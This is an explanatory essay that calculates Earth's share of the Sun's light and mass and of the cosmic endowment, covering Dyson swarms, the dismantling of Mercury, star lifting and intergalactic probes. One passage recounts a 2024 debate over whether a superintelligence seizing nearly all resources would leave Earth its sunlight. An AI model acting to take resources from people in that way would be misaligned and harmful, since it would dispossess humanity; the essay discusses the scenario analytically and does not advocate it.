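# Earth's share of the matter, energy and time that an expanding civilization could reach

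## The two quantities being compared

If humanity kept Earth, and something else took every other resource that anyone setting out from here could ever reach, humanity would have a little under one part in two billion of the Sun's light. It would have about one part in 10^29 or 10^30 of all the starlight within reach (10^30 is a one followed by thirty zeros). The following sections derive these figures and test the assumptions behind them.

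The "something else" is usually an artificial intelligence, because the question became prominent in an argument over what such a system would leave to people, but the arithmetic is the same whoever takes the rest.

### The reservation and the endowment

A *terrestrial reservation* is an arrangement in which humanity keeps only Earth and the sunlight falling on it. It excludes the Moon, the asteroids and any solar collector that gathers light that would otherwise miss Earth. The ratio is the same whether humanity chose the arrangement or was forced into it after losing a fight.

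The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Published descriptions agree on the idea but differ a good deal on the size. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, estimates that probes from present-day Earth could reach about 4×10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the endowment as the physical resources now accessible to humanity and cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 stars. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), puts 10^21 to 10^23 stars inside the region that a light signal sent today could eventually reach. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter as light would, so assumptions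 about speed could account for much of the disagreement.

### Powers of ten, and what to count

A spread of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would make most estimates useless, but it matters less here because the ratio is so extreme. When quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add. If the true number of reachable stars is a hundred times lower than an estimate, the answer changes by two orders of magnitude out of about thirty.

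What we choose to count can matter more than how precisely we count it. Within the solar system, humanity's share would be one eighth if we counted planets. But Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of its light. The largest and smallest of these fractions differ by more than eight orders of magnitude.

Whether light or mass is the relevant quantity depends on what the resources are for. Light is the natural unit for anyone who plans to use solar power. The essay *On Eating the Sun* (2025) makes a case for mass instead. The Sun holds the vast majority of the matter within four light years of Earth, and the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the top speed of an ideal computer is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass (E = mc²). For someone building computers near that limit, a star's mass is therefore more valuable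 than its light. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but solar panels already exist, which is a reason to begin with light.

The two quantities can also be compared in years. The EA Forum entry cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth can sustain life for about another billion years if no disaster intervenes. According to Ord, the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

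*Power* is energy per second, measured in watts. An *energy stock* is the total energy that a source can ever release, measured in joules. The sunlight reaching Earth has a power of about 2×10^17 watts, which over a billion years adds up to a stock of roughly 6×10^33 joules. If two sources have the same power but one lasts a thousand times longer, that one releases a thousand times the energy. Humanity's share of the power available today can therefore differ from its share of all the energy that anyone will ever use, so a claim about "Earth's share" is ambiguous if it could refer to either.

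### Why the endowment has an edge

The endowment is finite because space is expanding. Galaxies beyond our Local Group are receding from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Ord compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. Expansion does not stretch objects that a force holds together, so atoms, planets and galaxies keep their size. Gravity also holds together the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies.

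Cosmologists describe the stretching of space with the *scale factor*, a(t), which is the scale of space at time t relative to its scale today, when a = 1. A galaxy's *proper distance* is its distance at a given moment. Dividing this by the scale factor at that moment gives its *comoving distance*. A galaxy that is now 3 billion light years away will have a proper distance of 6 billion light years when the scale factor reaches 2, but its comoving distance will still be 3 billion light years. Far galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on a map drawn in comoving distance, so how much a civilization could reach depends on how large a sphere it could cover on that map.

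On such a map, light covers less distance each year as the universe expands. It covers one comoving light year per year today and will cover half of one when the scale factor is 2. If the expansion were slow enough, light could still reach any given galaxy eventually, but the expansion is speeding up. Ord writes that in the long run lengths will double every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much of the map in each such period as in the one before, so the total distance it can cover is finite. For light that leaves Earth now, that total is about 16.5 billion light years, the radius of what Ord calls the *affectable universe*. Spacecraft of a given speed could reach a smaller sphere inside it, the *reachable region*.

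Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998. According to NASA's *Dark Energy*, two teams observing a type of exploding star whose true brightness is known found that distant ones looked dimmer than they should. The stars were farther away than expected, and the best explanation was that the expansion had sped up. Whatever causes this is called *dark energy*. Its nature is unknown, but it makes up roughly 70% of the energy in the universe.

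The *standard cosmological model*, written ΛCDM, makes the simplest assumption about dark energy, that its density is the same everywhere and at all times. The Greek letter lambda (Λ) stands for this dark energy, and CDM stands for cold dark matter, an unseen form of matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. As space grows, ordinary and dark matter thin out while dark energy keeps the same density, so dark energy makes up a growing share of the total and the acceleration never ends. The figure of 16.5 billion light years depends on the assumption of constant density, which Ord adopts while warning that the science is not settled.

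Observations since then have added to the doubt. The Dark Energy Survey mapped galaxies, and its final results do not quite fit the leading theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines the survey's data with those of another project and finds a 2.3 sigma departure from constant dark energy. Chance would produce a deviation that large about one time in fifty, which is weak evidence by the standards of physics. Physicists still usually start by assuming that dark energy is constant.

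### Collecting the light of a star, a galaxy and more

To use all of a star's light, a civilization would have to surround the star with collectors. The physicist Freeman Dyson described this possibility in 1960 and credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). In a letter of clarification the same year, Dyson explained that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". A *Dyson swarm* in this sense is a cloud of solar collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Films and novels tend to show a solid shell instead, but Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains why a shell would fail. One reason is that the star exerts no net pull on a uniform sphere around it, so nothing would hold the sphere in place, and a small disturbance could send it drifting into the star.

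Humanity is nowhere near building a Dyson sphere. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023) estimates that the solar panels now in Earth orbit have an area of very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre and block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light. A layer one centimetre thick around the Sun, at Earth's distance, would take about as much material as Earth contains. Anyone who wanted all of the Sun's light would therefore also have a use for the matter in planets, and Dyson argued that taking planets apart for this purpose was possible in principle.

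The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev turned the same line of thought into a scale in 1964. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces the original wording. Type I was a civilization at about the technological level of Earth at the time, Type II could harness the energy of its own star, and Type III commanded energy on the scale of its galaxy. Later writers raised Type I to the use of all the sunlight that falls on a planet, which is a tidier definition and suits a terrestrial reservation better. Ord also adds a fourth level, based on the affectable universe. Earlier versions of a fourth level used "the universe" or the observable universe, most of which nobody from Earth could ever reach.

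| Level | Power in Kardashev's scale | Power in Ord's scale | Earth's sunlight as a share of Ord's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 4×10^12 W | 2×10^17 W | all of it |
| Star | 4×10^26 W | 4×10^26 W | 5×10^-10 |
| Galaxy | 4×10^37 W | 4×10^37 W | 5×10^-21 |
| Affectable universe | none | 4×10^46 W | 5×10^-30 |

The step from planet to star is about nine orders of magnitude, from star to galaxy eleven, and from galaxy to affectable universe nine, for a total of twenty-nine. The bottom row adds up the light that galaxies emit now. This sum is a fair measure of scale, but no civilization could ever collect all that light at once, because reaching even half of the galaxies would take about 30 billion years at light speed.

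A tiny share can still be a large amount. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, so using all the sunlight that falls on Earth would give humanity more than ten thousand times the power it uses today.

### Where the comparison comes from

The subject's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with suns that light empty rooms while "our great common endowment of negentropy", the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work, runs down. Bostrom used the Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has around 10^13 stars, rather than trying to count everything within reach. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the supercluster is a small part of what a civilization might colonize but big enough to make the point, and that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will get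 there first.

Bostrom measured the loss from delay by converting each year of unused starlight into lives that people could have lived. He concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the total, while a catastrophe could forfeit all of it. On a utilitarian reckoning, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers extinction and any event that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Permanent confinement to one planet would seem to fall under it, even if everyone on the planet lived well.

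According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase now typically mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, rather than from a late one. The size of that loss depends more on the total resources within reach than on how much is lost each year. Ord's work on causal limits puts an upper bound on that total. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe today are close enough for anything done on Earth to affect them.

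The version of the question about Earth's own sunlight dates from 2024, when some advocates of rapid AI development were claiming that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm wide enough to keep Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's output. He argued that the small size of this share is no reason to give it up for something one does not want. Both sides accept that the share is small, and they disagree about what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's output, and the same sunlight is a share some twenty orders of magnitude smaller when compared with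 the affectable universe.

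## Earth's share of the Sun's light and the solar system's matter

The Sun shines equally in every direction, so Earth's share of its light depends only on how big Earth looks from the Sun. Picture a sphere centred on the Sun whose radius is Earth's distance, d. All of the Sun's light crosses that sphere, which has an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share is one area divided by the other:

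πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius at the equator, R, is 6,378 km, and its average distance from the Sun, d, is 149.6 million km. R/d is therefore 4.26×10^-5, and the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, (R/d)²/4, is 4.54×10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion.

The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets a standard value of 3.828×10^26 watts for the Sun's output. Earth intercepts 1.74×10^17 watts of that. Multiplying the area of Earth's disc by the 1,361 watts that each square metre receives at Earth's distance gives the same result, but this is not an independent check, because astronomers calculate the Sun's total output from that same measurement.

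Earth's share of the Sun's light is among the most secure numbers in this subject. Earth's orbit is slightly oval, so the share is about 7% higher in January than in July. Counting the lowest 100 km of the atmosphere as part of the disc would add about 3%. The Sun's slow brightening does not change the share, because it raises the light reaching Earth and the Sun's total output in the same proportion.

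### What Earth can do with its light

Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, according to NASA, so roughly 5×10^16 watts return to space and 1.2×10^17 watts warm the planet. People could capture some of the reflected light by covering bright surfaces with dark solar panels. But nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and a planet that reflected nothing would have to be about 24°C hotter to radiate it all away, not counting any further effects on the climate. Keeping today's climate would therefore limit people to about 70% of the light. That is a large loss to people on Earth, but it changes Earth's share of the Sun's light by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

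Earth still receives far more energy from the Sun than humanity uses. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules) in 2025. That is an average of about 19 trillion watts, well above Ord's figure of 12 trillion. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times as much, and the part Earth reflects is more than 2,500 times as much. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat, so these ratios understate how far sunlight exceeds humanity's needs.

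In Wiblin and Shulman's podcast interview about an economy run by AI, the researcher Carl Shulman calculates that capturing 5% or 10% of Earth's sunlight would provide about a million watts per person, compared with the roughly 100 watts that a human body uses.

### Earth's share of the matter

There is no single answer for mass. JPL's *Astrodynamic Parameters*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists each planet's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant G. Astronomers know this product much more precisely than they know G itself, and G cancels when one mass is divided by another. The table yields these shares for Earth, not counting the Moon as part of it:

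| Total | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The four rocky planets | 50.6% |
| All eight planets | 0.22% |
| The eight planets and the Sun | 3.0×10^-6 |

Jupiter accounts for most of the drop between the first two rows, since it has 71% of all planetary mass. The Sun accounts for the rest, because all the planets together have little more than a thousandth of its mass.

Moons, asteroids and comets make little difference to the first row unless the most distant icy bodies have as much total mass as one estimate suggests. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) lists masses for the moons, the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and adding them lowers Earth's share of the solid matter only to about 48%. But the paper also lists 2×10^25 kg for the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies that begins some 2,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth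 is. If that estimate is right, Earth has less than a fifth of the solid matter.

The total that matters depends on what someone wants to build. Capturing sunlight requires solid material for collectors, but relatively little of it. A centimetre-thick layer at Earth's distance from the Sun would use about one Earth mass, but a swarm of collectors could be thinner and closer in. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes spreading half the mass of Mercury, which has 5.5% of Earth's mass, over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit. This gives 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron.

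The minimum mass may be far lower. Wright calculates that sunlight would blow away simple collectors lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre. At that limit, a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh about 3.4×10^19 kg, or a ten-thousandth of Mercury. That is less than a twentieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, as listed in *Numbers about the solar system III*, a table from the French astronomical institute IMCCE. Real collectors would weigh more because they would need structure and machinery.

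Extra material would also bring the builder little extra energy. A swarm at Earth's distance and room temperature could in theory turn about 95% of the sunlight into useful work, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*. A larger, colder swarm would waste less, but halving the waste takes sixteen times the mass. This kind of builder would use all the sunlight long before it used all the rock, so Earth's half of the rocky planets' mass is a poor measure of its share of the resources that limit the builder.

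Hydrogen should be counted separately, because a builder with fusion reactors could use it as fuel. According to NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*, the Sun is about 72% hydrogen. Earth's oceans weigh about 1.4×10^21 kg, of which a ninth is hydrogen. That is roughly one part in 10^10 of the Sun's supply, an even smaller share than Earth gets of the Sun's light. Water deep in the mantle could make the hydrogen share several times larger, but it would still be tiny. The giant planets hold less fuel than the Sun, but it is easier to get at. Harry estimates that they contain 3.8×10^26 kg of usable fusion fuel, a mix of hydrogen and helium, and that it could release 4.9×10^40 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about four million years.

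The last possibility is to count the Sun's whole mass, as Jessica Taylor does for computers in *On Eating the Sun*. Computation that can run backwards need not use up its energy, so a machine could in principle keep the energy in its mass while it works. At its present brightness, the Sun would take about 15 trillion years to radiate as much energy as its mass contains, far longer than it will shine. Counted by mass, Earth's share is three parts in a million (the table's bottom row), more than 6,000 times its share of the light. The Sun's light and its mass each represent far more energy than anything on Earth.

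### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for the swarm begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines would use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space, where factories would turn it into collectors. These would beam power back to Mercury for more mining. The plan assumes that:

- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that falls on them as power at Mercury;
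- a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and the rest into processing and losses;
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.

A rough calculation shows why the growth is so fast. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, and the first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts, of which 300 million go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting each kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so about 34 kg leave Mercury every second, and half of this becomes collectors. At 3.9 kg per square metre, five years of mining yields nearly 700 square kilometres. If every cycle multiplied the area by 700, six cycles would be enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, Mercury is completely disassembled in 31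 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would presumably take another five years after that.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and this is true of the efficiencies. If only a thousandth of the power went into lifting, each cycle would multiply the area by 7 instead of 700, and the project would still take only about a century.

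The five-year cycle is the weakest assumption. The total time is almost proportional to the cycle's length, and nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Freitas for a self-copying probe that would need 500 years per copy, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. With a cycle that long, dismantling Mercury would take two or three thousand years.

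The cycle also has to stay at five years while the amount of material grows enormously, and heat makes that doubtful. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8×10^30 joules. If lifting accounts for a tenth of the energy used, the other nine tenths come to about 1.6×10^31 joules, most of it in the last four years. If all of this became heat at Mercury's surface, each square metre would have to radiate well over a billion watts, more than twenty times what a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. A surface kept at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C) would need roughly 100,000 years to radiate the same heat. Builders could do much better by wasting less energy and by processing the material in orbit, where they could spread out large radiators. But the paper leaves cooling as an unresolved concern, at least for the planet's core, and exponential growth does not solve it.

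None of this changes the ratio much. The Sun has about five billion years of steady burning left, so even a delay of 100,000 years would waste only about 1/50,000 of its remaining light.

The choice of planet is also open. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), for example, proposes Mars as the production site, citing its milder surface conditions, easier access and wider range of materials, though sunlight there is about fifteen times weaker than at Mercury.

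Keeping a swarm intact could be harder than building it. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that collisions would destroy a dense swarm on completely random orbits within about a year. Armstrong and Sandberg expect orderly orbits and small course corrections to prevent this. Harry is less confident, because the swarm would need constant steering and asteroids would keep hitting it. If a civilization could maintain only a tenth of a full swarm, Earth's sunlight would equal about 4.5×10^-9 of what the swarm collected, ten times the fraction for a full swarm.

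### Removing matter from the Sun

To use the Sun's mass, a builder would have to remove it from the Sun, a process usually called *star lifting*. David Criswell popularized the idea in 1985. One method would use a swarm of mirrors to focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there moved fast enough to escape.

Lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes at least 1.9×10^11 joules, by the IAU's constants. That is about a hundred times the energy needed at Jupiter and twenty thousand times that needed at Mercury. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, studied star lifting as a way to stop the Sun from brightening, which would require removing about 2×10^19 kg a year. They estimated that this would take at least 0.033% of the Sun's output. At the same efficiency, the whole output could lift about 6×10^22 kg a year, a little less than the mass of the Moon, and removing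 the entire Sun would take around 30 million years. They also cite an estimate that driving the material off as a stronger solar wind would take about a hundred times more energy per kilogram, in which case removing the Sun would take about three billion years.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Taylor's forecast in *On Eating the Sun*, which predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, fuel and other supplies within 10,000 years. Taylor argues that rival groups would need more machines to compete, and that a single coordinated power would also want them and could convert them to other uses later. A reader's reply objects that the conversion would take longer, because pulling the Sun apart would require as much energy as it puts out in roughly 20 million years.

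The objection rules out doing the job in 10,000 years on sunlight alone, but not with the Sun's own material as fuel. The fusion reaction that Harry proposes for the giant planets releases 1.3×10^14 joules per kilogram, so each kilogram of fuel could lift nearly 700 kg off the Sun if no energy were lost. To meet Taylor's 10,000-year deadline, though, the builder would have to run reactors at more than a thousand times the Sun's present power the whole time and get rid of their waste heat.

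## How far an expanding civilization could travel

Nearly all of the cosmic endowment lies in other galaxies. The number of galaxies a civilization could reach depends on how fast its spacecraft travel and when they leave, but nothing it sends out can go farther than light sent at the same time.

### The limit for light

In a short time dt, light covers a distance of c dt, where c is its speed. Space has by then grown by the scale factor a, so on the comoving map the light advances only c dt/a. The *Hubble parameter*, H, is the rate at which space grows in proportion to its size, which means that a increases by aH dt in the same time. Replacing dt with da/(aH) and adding up all the steps from today (a = 1) to the infinite future gives r, the total comoving distance that light leaving now can cover:

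r = (c/H₀) ∫ da / (a² E(a)), from a = 1 to a = ∞

E(a) = √(Ωr a⁻⁴ + Ωm a⁻³ + ΩΛ)

H₀ is the Hubble parameter today, and E(a) is the Hubble parameter at scale factor a divided by H₀. Ωr, Ωm and ΩΛ are the present shares of radiation, matter and dark energy in the universe's energy density. The density of matter falls as 1/a³ because volume grows as a³. The density of radiation falls as 1/a⁴ because expansion also stretches its waves, which lowers their energy. The density of dark energy stays constant. The formula holds for flat space, and space is very nearly flat.

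Ord uses c/H₀ = 14.4 billion light years, Ωr = 0.000098, Ωm = 0.308 and ΩΛ = 0.692. A change of variable makes the result easy to check. With u = 1/a, the integral becomes:

∫ du / √(Ωr u⁴ + Ωm u³ + ΩΛ), from u = 0 to u = 1

The integrand equals 1 today (u = 1) and rises to 1.20 in the infinite future (u = 0), so the integral lies between 1 and 1.2, and its value is 1.145. Multiplying this by 14.4 billion light years gives the radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years.

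Dark energy keeps this distance finite. In a flat universe containing only matter, the expression would be 1/u^1.5, which rises so steeply near u = 0 that the total is infinite. Cosmologists call the limit the *event horizon*, and Davis (2025) notes in *The Expanding Universe* that it exists only if the expansion accelerates. Light leaving now will cover almost half of the 16.5 billion light years in the next 11 billion years, while cosmic distances double. Covering the rest would take forever, but by Ord's figures light would reach 90% of the reachable galaxies within 60 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

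The radius is fairly secure if the standard cosmological model is right. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) gives 16.6 billion light years, using slightly different values. The largest known disagreement is over H₀, the present expansion rate. According to Davis, measurements of nearby objects give a faster expansion than fits to the radiation left over from the early universe. The gap is about five sigma, far too large to be chance. If H₀ were 8% higher than Ord's value and nothing else changed, the radius would fall to 15.3 billion light years and the volume would shrink by about a fifth, or a tenth of an order of magnitude.

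### Two distances that people confuse with it

The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. This radius is how far light has already come, and the same integral gives it when run from a = 0, the Big Bang, to a = 1. Using it for the cosmic endowment would overstate the volume by a factor of 22.

The *Hubble radius*, c/H₀, is 14.4 billion light years. Galaxies at that distance are receding from us at the speed of light, but light can still cross the gap between us and some galaxies farther away. Davis and Lineweaver, in *Expanding Confusion*, found textbooks and research papers containing the mistaken claim that it cannot. Light that sets out towards us from just beyond the Hubble radius loses ground at first. But H falls over time even though the expansion is accelerating, so the Hubble radius grows and can overtake the light, which then starts to make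 progress. The same holds for light going the other way. About a third of the affectable universe lies beyond the Hubble radius.

Davis and Lineweaver suggest two reasons why the mistake is so common. Light from an object at the event horizon is stretched without limit, which in special relativity would mean the object was moving at the speed of light. Also, the steady-state theory, once a popular rival to the Big Bang, predicted exactly exponential expansion, for which the two distances are the same.

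### Travelling slower than light

A spacecraft that always moves at a fraction f of light speed, relative to the galaxies around it, covers f times the comoving distance that light does, so the region it can reach has f³ times the volume of the region light can reach. At half of light speed, this region has a radius of 8.25 billion light years and an eighth of the volume of the affectable universe.

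A craft can't maintain such a speed by coasting, because the expansion of space slows it down. It could run its engines throughout, but a more practical method is to stop at a galaxy, build new craft and launch them at full speed. Olson cites simulations in which every newly settled galaxy launches craft at all the others within a certain distance. The frontier advances at a nearly constant speed on the comoving map for a wide range of craft speeds and hop lengths.

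Stops would slow the expansion, however. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that the frontier's speed depends on both the settlers' spacecraft and the time they spend gathering energy. A hop of 10 million light years at half of light speed takes 20 million years. A stop of a thousand years would hardly matter, but one of 5 million years would cut the average speed to 40% of light speed and the volume finally reached by about half.

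The f³ rule becomes unreliable at low speeds. Ord calculates that a civilization needs to travel at about 2% of light speed to get far enough for the uneven distribution of galaxies to average out. Below about 0.2% of light speed, its craft might not escape the Milky Way. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is about 35 times slower than that 0.2% threshold.

The other case is a craft that accelerates once and then coasts. The galaxies it passes are receding in the direction it is going, so it moves more and more slowly relative to whatever is nearby. Its momentum falls in proportion to 1/a. With speeds measured as fractions of light speed, let p be the launch speed times the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²), which is the factor by which relativity slows a moving clock. The craft's speed at scale factor a is then:

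v = p / √(p² + a²)

A craft launched at 50% of light speed (p = 0.577) slows to 28% by the time the expansion of space has doubled distances. One launched at 99% (p = 7.02) slows only to 96%. Other sources of drag have little effect. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the background radiation filling space would slow their probes by less than one part in 10 billion over a billion years.

Multiplying each step of the light integral by this speed gives the coasting distance. Armstrong and Sandberg solved the equivalent equations numerically and published distances in parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). The last column below gives the distance at a sustained speed, calculated using their values for the universe's expansion.

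| Launch speed | Coasting distance | Galaxies reached by coasting | Distance at sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 billion parsecs (4.0 billion light years) | 1.16 × 10^8 | 7.7 billion light years |
| 80% | 2.33 billion parsecs (7.6 billion light years) | 7.62 × 10^8 | 12.4 billion light years |
| 99% | 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light years) | 4.13 × 10^9 | 15.3 billion light years |

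### Half of light speed, worked both ways

The two papers seem to disagree by a factor of 19 about how many galaxies a civilization could reach at 50% of light speed. Ord counts about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe before rounding up to 20 billion. A civilization expanding at that speed could reach an eighth of the volume, which holds about 2.2 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg get 116 million.

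Most of the gap comes from coasting. A craft launched at half of light speed gets only 52% as far if it coasts, so it can reach only about one seventh of the volume (0.52³). Armstrong and Sandberg's paper also uses older cosmological values, with a faster expansion and more dark energy, which put the limit for light at about 15.5 billion light years. That accounts for another factor of 1.2 in volume.

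The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the density of galaxies. Ord assumes about 0.0009 galaxies in a cube a million light years on each side, while Armstrong and Sandberg's counts imply about 0.0004. (The density they state would give counts about 10% lower than the ones they published.) They counted only "bright" galaxies, so much of this difference may come from how a galaxy is defined. The volumes themselves differ by a factor of about eight.

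An expanding civilization could stop along the way and launch new craft. Suppose a craft launched at half the speed of light stopped about 11 billion years from now, when cosmic expansion had doubled the distances between galaxies, and sent out a successor at the same speed. With Ord's values, that one stop would extend the range from 4.3 to 5.4 billion light years and nearly double the reachable volume.

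### A probe for every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the solar system could launch the whole expansion by itself, with only a few staging points along the way. Each probe would carry a *replicator*, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. After reaching another galaxy, the replicator would build a Dyson swarm and launch probes to the other stars there.

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator with a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The figure is based on an analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. The paper's upper limit is 500 tonnes, from Freitas's 1980 design.

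A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, would bring the probes up to speed using power from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. The probes would then need fuel only for braking, but that is still most of their mass. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed, Δv, to the exhaust speed, w, and the masses before and after the burn:

Δv = c tanh((w/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

The mass ratio m₀/m₁ grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. A fission rocket whose exhaust moves at 4% of light speed needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes to bring 30 grams to a stop from half of light speed, a ratio of about a million to one. Armstrong and Sandberg consider four kinds of probe. They calculate launch times by assuming that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and that half of this becomes the probes' kinetic energy.

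| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass per probe | Number of probes | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2.3 × 10^8 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 × 10^9 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 1.7 × 10^11 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
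| None | 99% | 1 kg | 1.7 × 10^11 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without rockets would be suitable only for very distant galaxies, because the expansion of space would have provided most of the slowing they need by the time they arrived. In the most energy-intensive case with small replicators, the launch would use as much energy as the Sun emits in about six hours. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about 1.5 million years.

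These totals don't show how hard each launch would be. A single fission probe leaves with 4.9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, about four fifths of the world's annual energy supply. Even at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a gun would have to be 14 million kilometres long to accelerate a probe to half of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid a long barrel, but present lasers are far too weak. The most powerful lasers that can run for long periods produce about a million watts, according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026). Pushing a ten-gram sail to 8.5% of light speed would take about 100 billion watts and a telescope array about a kilometre across.

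### Braking

Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of their design are their assumptions about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies.

The launch mass depends exponentially on exhaust speed. Bailer-Jones describes a fission rocket design with an exhaust speed of 1.7% of light speed, less than half of what the 35-tonne probe needs. At that exhaust speed, stopping 30 grams from half of light speed would take about 3 billion tonnes at launch, and Mercury probably has enough uranium for only about a thousand such probes. Fusion could provide a faster exhaust. Daedalus, a British fusion rocket study from the 1970s, aimed for an exhaust speed of 3.3% of light speed, which would reduce the launch mass to about 500 tonnes. Sending two of these probes to every galaxy in range would take about seven hours of the Sun's output. But Daedalus is far beyond present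 technology, since laser fusion has so far released about 10,000 times less energy per fuel pellet than the design required.

Armstrong and Sandberg leave out the slowing caused by the expansion of space when they calculate how much fuel a probe needs. A fission probe launched at half the speed of light would slow to 28% of light speed by the time the expansion had doubled the distances between galaxies. It could then stop with a starting mass of about 40 kg instead of 31 tonnes. The probe would reach more than 60% of the galaxies in its range later than that, and at lower speeds, so it would need the heavy loads of braking fuel only for the nearer galaxies.

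A *magnetic sail* could reduce the fuel needed. A current in a superconducting loop would create a magnetic field that drags on the charged particles in a galaxy's gas. Bailer-Jones writes that such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even with materials that do not yet exist. That makes them too heavy for a probe of a few grams or kilograms, but perhaps not for a 500-tonne replicator.

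### Dust

At these speeds a speck of dust carries the energy of a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, comparable to a grenade, and repair any lesser damage. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 × 10^-12 kg is enough to destroy it. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is:

R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the longest trips at 99% of light speed, R is 31, so the civilization launches 40 probes at each galaxy. For the slower probes, R is less than 2.

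They warn that if large grains were ten times as common, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, but their formula gives a less pessimistic result. At 99% of light speed, the number of probes needed per galaxy (R) would rise to nearly 10^15 for the most distant galaxies, but it would be only 31 for those a tenth as far away, at 1.3 billion light years. At half of light speed, two probes per galaxy would still be enough, because only heavier grains could destroy them and they would hit fewer of those.

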